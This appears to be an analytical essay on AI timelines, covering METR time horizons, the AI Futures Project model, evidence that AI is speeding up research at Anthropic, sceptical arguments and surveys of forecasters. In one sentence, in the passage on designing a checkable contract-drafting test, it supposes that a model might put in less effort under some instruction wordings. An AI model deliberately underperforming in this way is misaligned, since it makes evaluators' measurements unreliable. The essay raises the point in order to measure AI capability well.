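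Paid test-takers may also use AI, even when the rules forbid it. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and it would be hard to supervise that person for four weeks. Suppose the person secretly uses AI and finishes in 80 hours. The task would count as an 80-hour task, and every model that completes it would get credit for only half the task's real length. This would understate AI progress more as AI improves.

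Researchers can fix the human standard at a past year, as the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel does with 2025, or let it rise as experts adopt better tools. The choice can make a difference of years in when AI counts as outperforming experts. In this invented example, each score is the number of correct answers out of 100 cases.

| Year | AI alone | Expert without AI | Expert with that year's AI |
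|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60 | 75 | 79 |
| 2027 | 77 | 75 | 85 |
| 2028 | 86 | 75 | 89 |
| 2029 | 92 | 75 | 91 |

The AI overtakes the fixed standard in 2027 and the rising one in 2029. The later date matters more for the forecast about expert supervision, because until then the expert still improves the AI's results. The earlier date is more useful for measuring how far AI has come, because its standard doesn't change. It's also the only one a forecaster can define precisely in advance, since nobody knows what tools experts will have in 2029.

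To set a fixed standard, researchers need to record now how well experts work without AI, or later researchers will have to guess. By 2029, it may be hard to find lawyers or programmers who still work without AI, and those who do may be out of practice or unusual in other ways.

### When is it fair to raise the bar?

Defenders of AI often complain that sceptics raise the standard every time a machine meets it, a pattern known as the AI effect. After a computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, many people decided that chess had never required much intelligence. The move from GPQA to FrontierMath and then to unsolved Erdős problems can look like the same pattern.

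The complaint is sometimes justified. Someone who treated low GPQA scores as proof that AI lacked expert knowledge can't consistently dismiss a score of 96% as mere memory. It would also be evasive to answer the FrontierMath result by citing GPT-6 Astra's 3% on the Erdős problems as proof that mathematicians are still better, because no mathematician had solved any of those problems before August.

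But many objections to a result would have been just as valid before it came in. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove a model was AGI, so repeating this after Astra scored 99.9% was not an excuse. It had also expected AI to need many more moves than people, and it openly reported that the best models did not. That openness is a good sign that its next, harder test won't simply be a way to avoid accepting this result.

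Correcting a faulty test is fair whether it raises or lowers AI scores. Epoch changed problems in FrontierMath because they were wrong, and this made high scores easier to get. Sceptics who want a correction that lowers AI scores should likewise be able to identify the faulty questions and explain what is wrong with them.

Adding work that a test left out is also fair if somebody can say how to measure it. For example, GDPval gives the model a complete brief, so a critic can usefully propose testing it with a vague one, which researchers can do. The objection that an AI "doesn't really understand the law" is useful only if the critic can name a case that the AI would get wrong and a good lawyer would get right.

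### Making a forecast that someone can check

Whatever happens, people will argue in 2029 about whether a claim such as "AI will draft contracts better than lawyers by the end of 2028" came true. A law firm could make the claim checkable by doing most of the preparation now.

The firm would write 200 briefs in 2026 and have experienced lawyers draft a contract from each. Half the lawyers would work under supervision without AI, and the other half would use the best AI tools available. The firm would keep the briefs and drafts secret until 2028. This sets the human standard while people can still meet it without AI, and keeps the briefs out of the models' training data. Today's best models should draft the contracts too, provided the companies running them agree not to store the briefs.

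The forecast has to include a pass mark. For example, the pass mark could be that graders who don't know who wrote each draft accept the AI's drafts without changes at least as often as drafts by the lawyers who used AI in 2026. With 100 drafts from those lawyers and 200 from the AI, chance could produce a difference of up to about 12 percentage points, so the firm should decide beforehand how it will treat a narrow result. It should also report the share of drafts containing a serious error, such as a missing liability clause.

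The forecast needs to describe the AI system just as exactly. It could allow any product on public sale and any harness, as long as no person helps and each contract costs less than $100. A refusal or an unfinished draft would count as a failure. The firm should run the test more than once and vary the wording of the instructions, in case the model puts in less effort under some wordings.

In 2028, the graders should mark a sample of the 2026 drafts again, mixed in with the new ones. If they accept fewer of the old drafts than the first graders did, the profession's standards have risen, and the firm can measure by how much. If the test has become too easy by then, the firm should give both the old test and its replacement to several models before retiring the old one. It should choose models that don't fail or ace either test.

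## Models that project when expert supervision stops being needed

A test written in 2026 and run in 2028 can show whether AI has overtaken lawyers by then, but it can't predict when that will happen. To estimate a date, forecasters extend a trend and choose the point on it at which experts could stop supervising. Both steps are open to dispute, and the choice of end point has had less scrutiny than the trend.

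### Extending the time horizon

The simplest projection uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, which is 50 times as long, or about 5.6 doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, a model would reach a one-year horizon about 20 months after GPT-6 Astra's launch in September 2026. At seven months per doubling, roughly the average since 2019, it would take about 40 months.

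Real work is harder than METR's tasks. In Naam's comparison, benchmark-based time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house ones. If that ratio stays constant, projections based on the benchmarks need about five more doublings of the time horizon.

| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours on METR's tasks | 20 months (May 2028) | 40 months (around the start of 2030) |
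| 2,000 hours on real work, with a constant lag | 38 months (late 2029) | 75 months (late 2032) |

The projection in the lower row does not hold if the lag is growing, and OpenAI's own figures suggest that it is. The success rates of its coding agents imply that their 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 10 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. If the horizon on METR's chart doubles every 3.6 months, the lag doubles in about a year. At OpenAI's slower pace, its agents would reach a 2,000-hour horizon at the end of 2030, over a year later than at METR's pace.

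The 80% horizon calculated from the same success rates rose only from 13 minutes to 16. If that trend continued, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in about 25 years. This figure is too uncertain to be a forecast, since it rests on a three-minute change between two rough estimates, but it shows how much the answer depends on the reliability required.

Forecasters also disagree about the horizon at which supervision ends. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, used to assume that AI would need an 80% horizon of three years to replace a company's programmers. In April he cut that to one year, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). That change alone shortens the forecast by 1.6 doublings of the horizon, or about six months at the recent pace. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead doubted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*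 (2026) that any finite horizon would be enough. A horizon also doesn't measure how serious a mistake would be.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and maintains a computer model of how AI might automate AI research. The model's August version forecasts two main milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

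The automated coder is a weaker milestone than it sounds, because it compares AI alone with people alone. Suppose a company's engineers can build 100 features a year without AI, the AI can build 120 without them, and together they can build 300. The milestone has passed, because the company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, but firing them would still reduce its output by 180 features a year. Supervision stops being useful only when AI alone does as well as people and AI together, which could be much later.

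The model tracks "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train an AI with improvements in algorithms. If a new AI is trained with twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, its effective compute is four times as high. As effective compute grows, AI automates more coding, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow faster still. It is hard to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and Lifland and colleagues now combine three methods of doing so.

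One measure is the time horizon, which has the problems already described. Another is revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's capability index, so the forecasters guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn and work backwards to the index score it would need. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how much computing power a company can sell.

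They give most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the people who use it. An uplift of 1x means no help at all, so they extend the growth of uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's central guesses in August were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and 20x for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to go from 1 to 19:

time needed = 5 months × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

That leads to May 2028. Changing one guess at a time gives the following results.

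| Changed input | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| AI speeds up coding 1.04x today | 44 |
| AI speeds up coding 1.2x today | 33 |
| AI speeds up coding 4x today | 13 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 10 months | 42 |
| An automated coder needs 10x | 16 |
| An automated coder needs 32x | 25 |
| An automated coder needs 100x | 33 |

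The required uplift matters least, since raising it from 20x to 100x adds only a year to the projection. Plausible values for today's uplift, which a company could seemingly measure, give dates that span 31 months, because 1.04x and 2x differ by a factor of 25 once 1 is subtracted from each. The projected wait is proportional to the doubling time, for which the evidence is thin. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which means that uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because one unusually strong model, Mythos Preview, had come out during that period. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who had the impression that growth was slower.

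The estimated doubling time is still right if staff always exaggerate by the same proportion, but it is too short if they have started to exaggerate more as AI became the main subject of conversation at work.

The full model also lets growth speed up as AI automates research, and it accounts for the months a company needs to train a new AI before it can use a better algorithm. The model assumes that AI companies go as fast as technically possible, so the forecasts would be too early if a law or an agreement slowed the companies down.

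### Each author's dates

The forecasters disagree, and their dates have changed a lot within a year. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August dates were slightly earlier again. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, gave an automated coder a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He thought the model's own figures, 70% and nearly 90%, were too confident.

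In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%, depending on the author. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a superhuman AI researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was an investigation by METR.

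### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In May, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was "too early to tell". METR, which had much better access, worked with Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use from 12 August to 29 October, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

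The published evidence is mostly a single series, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards. METR estimates the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, and Lewis's doubt that points on the Epoch index are equal steps applies here too.

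Unlike outsiders, METR could see when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, including models the company never sold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone fit a different explanation, in which Mythos Preview was a single jump and progress then continued at the old pace. The internal models make that explanation hard to defend.

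METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present speed-up, but that other factors mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic had credited the gains in Mythos Preview to human research.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. A committee of the British parliament asked for the missing material, but White (2026), who runs Anthropic's UK office, refused in a letter of 4 December because it could help other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify, and broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

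Anthropic's earlier public statements were more reassuring than its private ones. In August the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, where Anthropic also said the true figure was plausibly above 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

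METR saw the data, took no payment and kept control of its conclusions, so its judgment of "roughly a factor of two" deserves a good deal of weight. The 80% deserves less because it is a guess about causes. The published numbers alone don't rule out a speed-up of 1.1.

### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why AI must speed up researchers by far more than twofold to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence.

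Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If each has supplied half of it and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If algorithms have supplied two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output without extra computing power takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra gets four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra's estimate for today is about 10 times.

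Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x, which seems to confirm the 10x estimate. But that estimate depends on AI having caused most of the acceleration, and it fits badly with other evidence. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. In October, coding agents at OpenAI finished only 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without help. Perhaps Anthropic's unreleased models are far better, or a researcher with many unreliable agents can still get through ten times the work. The index may also have risen faster than the ability it's supposed to measure.

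### Measured speedups and staff surveys

Controlled studies have found far less uplift than staff report. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. Afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) announced newer data in February, and Lifland and colleagues give its uplift estimates as 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thinks these are too low, because programmers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it.

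| Evidence | Uplift |
|---|---|
| METR's trial with early-2025 tools | 0.84x |
| METR's newer data | 1.04x to 1.2x |
| Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate for AI research labour, cited in August 2026 | 1.7x |
| Kokotajlo's guess for coding, August 2026 | 2x |
| Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | 4x |
| Cotra's inference from METR's assessment | about 10x |
| Anthropic staff's informal reports, autumn 2026 | about 12x |

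The rows cover different people, tools and work, so some of the spread is real. An Anthropic researcher has stronger models and much more computing power than an open-source programmer had in early 2025. But the survey figures also have problems. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and thought its staff survey was weak evidence because of the sample size, the wording, and how badly people had judged their own speed in earlier studies. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal 4x would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all AI and have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt, who wrote it, considers that very unlikely.

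People can also overestimate the time AI saves them by counting work they wouldn't otherwise have done. Someone who uses AI to make ten charts in an hour may truthfully report that making them by hand would have taken all day. But without AI, that person would have made only the two charts that mattered.

Measures of output have the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as much code per engineer per day as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) argues that the increase still implies an uplift of more than 2x for researchers, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In one simple model where code contributes a third of the value of research, eight times the code gives twice the research if nothing else changes, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa,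 and AI-written code may well be longer than it needs to be.

Anthropic could settle much of this by randomly assigning some teams to work with last year's models for a month. It would lose some research time, but the result would be more useful than another survey.

### What the November revision rests on

METR's figures of 1.9 and 80% imply that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Lifland and colleagues used that number in several ways.

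| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI automates its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising uplift from each index point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
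| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's reading of it, so one error could shift them together. If the 1.4 that METR got from all developers' models is closer to the truth, AI's contribution would be about 1.3x. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected 1.15x to 1.3x for this year, so that result would hardly call for a revision.

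The last method, which keeps only the runs that match METR's figure, needs the most care. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the model put the chance of a 1.7x speed-up by November below 4%, so this method discards nearly all of the model's earlier predictions. Whether that is reasonable depends on how far the measurement can be trusted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR would report a factor this high 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were not. The chance that it's true would then rise from 4% to 25%, and the slower runs would still deserve three-quarters of the weight.

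The forecasters had other reasons to update their forecasts, including years of progress that beat most predictions. They also acknowledged that the model had been wrong and called their explanation of why highly preliminary.

### The case for slower arrival

The best-known argument against short timelines is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the economy as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. They distinguish between better AI methods, the products people build with them, and the changes organisations make to use those products. Benchmarks mostly measure the methods. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up clearly in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories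 around many small motors and retrained workers.

The need to find rare failures also slows the removal of expert supervision in risky work. Self-driving cars could handle most roads long before they were reliable enough to carry passengers without a human driver, and companies could only find the rare failures by driving more miles. Narayanan and Kapoor think medicine, law and other high-stakes fields will follow the same path, with AI gaining autonomy in small steps, each justified by experience from the last. Even with a very capable model, a hospital can't learn how patients fare over ten years without waiting that long.

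They therefore expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI by specifying what it should do, monitoring it and limiting the damage when it fails. On this view, jobs will shift toward supervision, and projections that it will stop being needed are wrong about the direction of change.

They also doubt that much improvement on human performance is possible in some kinds of judgment. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. The prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. The professionals and the best AI programs finished the summer 2026 tournament almost level. Two years earlier the AI programs were well behind, so the next few tournaments will be a fair test.

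A separate objection is that physical limits could slow progress. AI companies have been increasing the computing power they use for training three- to fourfold a year, and keeping that up beyond 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. Data centres also need power stations and grid connections, which take years to build. If computing power accounts for half of all progress and stops growing, a 3.6-month doubling time becomes about seven months, or longer if researchers also run short of computing power for experiments. In the first row of the table at the start of this section, that means going from the left column to the right. Training data could run short too, which Lifland suspects would lengthen the timelines somewhat, at least if AI-generated data proves hard to rely on.

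Halstead mentions that AI may become technically stronger faster than it becomes trustworthy. Uplift would then stop growing as expected, because people would still have to check everything. GPT-6 Astra's faulty experiment at Epoch is an early example.

Coding is an unusually favourable place to start because an AI can run tests on its code thousands of times a day. An AI that designs cancer treatments might work ten times as fast as an oncologist, but its developers would still have to wait three years to learn which patients survived. If a company needs 240 cases with known outcomes before it trusts a model, and outcomes take three years, a faster model won't help it reach that number by the end of 2027.

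### The replies

The argument from slow adoption is weakest inside AI companies. Their staff can use a new model months before customers get it, they don't need a regulator's permission to let it write code, and they have strong reasons to reorganise their work around it. If AI research is the first job to be automated, slow adoption in hospitals doesn't delay it. A very capable AI might then shorten some of the other delays, for instance by finding early signs of how a patient will do in three years.

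That reply works for the superhuman AI researcher, but much less well for the claim that experts in general will soon be unnecessary. AI could be doing all of Anthropic's research in 2028 while a doctor still signs every prescription, and both groups of forecasters could then say they had been right.

METR's assessment is also a partial answer to the argument about computing power, since progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Unfortunately, Anthropic removed the details of the bottlenecks, and a limit that would start to matter around 2030 wouldn't be visible yet.

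Some careful forecasts of slower progress already look too conservative. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecast that AI was unlikely to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. This May, Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% reliability was 3 hours 6 minutes. A working month is about 54 times as long, so if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a model would reach it in early 2028, close to the essay's date. The essay's other point still holds, which is that even this would not amount to fully automated AI research.

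The replies are less convincing for fields with slow feedback. Models fell short on both of METR's judgment tasks in November, though Todd's estimate that hard-to-check skills lag by only a couple of years may still be right. Newsroom America reported that Kapoor wasn't surprised by the results and welcomed METR's attempt to test more open-ended work.

### What each side expects by the end of 2027

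Lifland and colleagues expect that by then at least one company will probably have AI researchers it would choose over the best human team. Todd, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 can be checked sooner. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes what would have to happen along the way and calls the prediction unlikely to come true.

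Narayanan and Kapoor give no such date, but their argument implies that by the end of 2027 benchmark scores will be much higher, AI companies will still employ researchers who direct and check the AI, and doctors and lawyers will still be responsible for its work.

METR's chart therefore can't show which of them is right. By December 2027, the horizon will be about 700 hours if it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, or about 180 hours if it doubles every seven months. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept either number. The horizon on OpenAI's own work is more useful for this. At its recent pace, it would reach only about 15 hours by then, which would be hard to reconcile with AI that could replace the researchers. A horizon of hundreds of hours would be just as hard to reconcile with decades of gradual change.

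An older survey suggests that both sides might accept another test, which is whether AI can beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would triple in speed for some two-year period before 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. When asked to suppose that AI had already passed the month-long test, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%. Supposing that AI had beaten people on day-long research tasks made little difference, since many of the forecasters already expected that to happen by 2027.

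## Surveys of forecasters and how past forecasts turned out

Eighteen forecasters are too few to show what informed people in general expect. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the much larger Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In the panel's eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked when AI would outperform professionals.

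### What the panel was asked

The panel's definition of AGI is one of the strictest in use. It requires a commercially available AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system is compared with professionals' performance in 2025, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

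The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Those dates leave out the one-in-five chance that it doesn't happen this century. Multiplying by 80% gives a rough overall forecast for the experts.

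| By the end of | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" is somewhat too early as a summary.

The word "every" probably adds more years than that. Suppose there are 400 mainly non-physical occupations, AI meets the standard in half of them by 2030, and the number remaining then halves every three years. AI would meet the standard in 90% of the occupations by 2037, but one would still remain in 2053. A forecaster who believed this could give the panel a date in the 2050s and still expect AI to outperform experts in half of these occupations within four years.

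The definition also doesn't say when expert supervision ends. A system could qualify even if it failed at a tenth of an architect's tasks and cost five times as much as the architect. An employer wouldn't replace the architect at that price. The system also only has to beat professionals as they worked in 2025, and professionals may do better with newer tools.

### A majority of the panel has to agree

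The panel is forecasting its own future opinion, which could lag behind the facts. If a system met the definition in 2040 but half the panel wanted to see three years of results from real workplaces, the correct forecast would be 2043. Agreement could also come too early if one impressive system persuaded panelists who hadn't checked every occupation.

An earlier project by the institute suggests that the second possibility is real. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and 74.8% by 2100. Linear interpolation gives about 42% by 2070. But in a survey after the tournament, which defined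 AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound change, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The definitions differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the superforecasters seem to have expected somebody to announce AGI well before AI could replace workers.

The institute had already misreported the answers to one question of this type. In the panel's first round, it described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would then choose each description as the best match. The average expert answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. The institute presented these predicted shares as the probability of each scenario.

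Readers objected in November 2025 that a share of votes isn't a probability. A panellist who answers 23% might be certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid", or might see a 23% chance that all of them will and a 77% chance that none will. The institute corrected its report, which now gives the expected share of panellists.

The readers also thought the slow scenario was too fast. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Panellists who expected less progress had no lower option. One of the report's authors agreed that the results should have included the words "best match" but defended the question, arguing that panellists could understand that "slow" covered anything slower, and that using the panel's later opinion makes it possible to reward good forecasts where no objective answer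 exists. The author added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. People who disagree that much about the present may mean quite different things by the same forecast.

The AGI question avoids the reporting mistake because it asks for the probability of a definite event, that a majority of the panellists will agree. The outcome still depends on how the panellists will read the definition.

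### Why other groups give other dates

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and US adults mostly the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think AI could by then handle at least 80% of what they do now. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do the work that fills 75% of their working hours by 2030, and US workers expected 28%.

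The AI researchers surveyed give much later dates than company leaders do. In a 2023 survey, the researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*.

| Who | When they said it | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 (median) |
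| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 (median) |
| Panel experts | Spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AI has all the cognitive abilities of people | 2030–2035 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI | By January 2029 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI is better than almost all people at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 |

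Much of this comes from differing definitions. The 2023 survey's dates for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. When both wordings get equal weight, the typical researcher gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A Nobel-level discovery is a much narrower goal than the panel's, because a single great result in one science would be enough.

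When Anthropic asks its staff and the public the same question about their own work, the staff are often thinking of programming and AI research, while the public includes nurses and truck drivers. The two groups could therefore give different answers and both be right. Sacher and colleagues also found that, among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic staff but 26% of US adults say it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less.

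Selection also affects survey results. People who expect AI to have very large effects are more likely to apply to Anthropic, but once there they also see its models before outsiders do. The survey can't separate these two influences. The expert panel can't either. Its economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts, with significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups, when chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the panellists worked for one of the five leading AI companies at the start, too few to reveal a gap like the one in Anthropic's survey. Selection may also explain part of the researchers' 13-year shift, because the 2023 survey had about four times as many participants as the previous one and drew them from six publication venues instead of two.

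Self-interest can also bias forecasts. A forum commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that company leaders' dates are weak evidence because they have strong incentives to be optimistic. That's reasonable, but people who fear AI also have a motive to predict close dates, which make a pause seem more urgent. Lifland and colleagues called for a pause in the same November post that moved their forecasts to 2027. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop frontier development. A motive doesn't make a forecast wrong, and the company leaders' record is better than the commenter implies.

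Forecasters still disagree a good deal about the facts when they all answer the same question. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The range from 2039 to 2065 describes the typical expert's own uncertainty. If the same split applies to AGI dates, the range for the whole panel would be about 1.4 times as wide, or 37 years instead of 26.

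### Forecasts that were too slow

Some of these groups' forecasts can now be scored. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. At the 2025 olympiad, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard with 35 of 42 points, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%.

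One such miss proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43. But most of the later misses on AI ability went in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. Someone who assumed that what these leaders said would take six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

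| Forecast | Made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 (AI researchers' median) | December 2024 | AI appears to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, according to Todd, and Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November |
| 60% chance that AI substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 (panel experts' median) | 2025 | The same results, about 14 years before the deadline |
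| OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | 2025 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| The best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 is 3.4 hours (panel experts) or 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | April–May 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May |

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Part of this jump came from repairing faulty problems, which made up about a third of the total. If no model could get credit for those problems before the repair, a model that scored 94% on the new version would have scored about 63% on the old one, still about twice the forecast.

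Before the survey closed, a new model almost matched the panel's forecast of a 3.4-hour time horizon by December. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so the forecast implied a doubling time of about seven months. That was close to METR's average since 2019, but since 2024 the horizon had been doubling about twice as fast. The experts' median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, which allowed at least three years for little more than one doubling from 3.4 hours. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from Claude Mythos Preview's result, a model would reach eight hours around October 2026.

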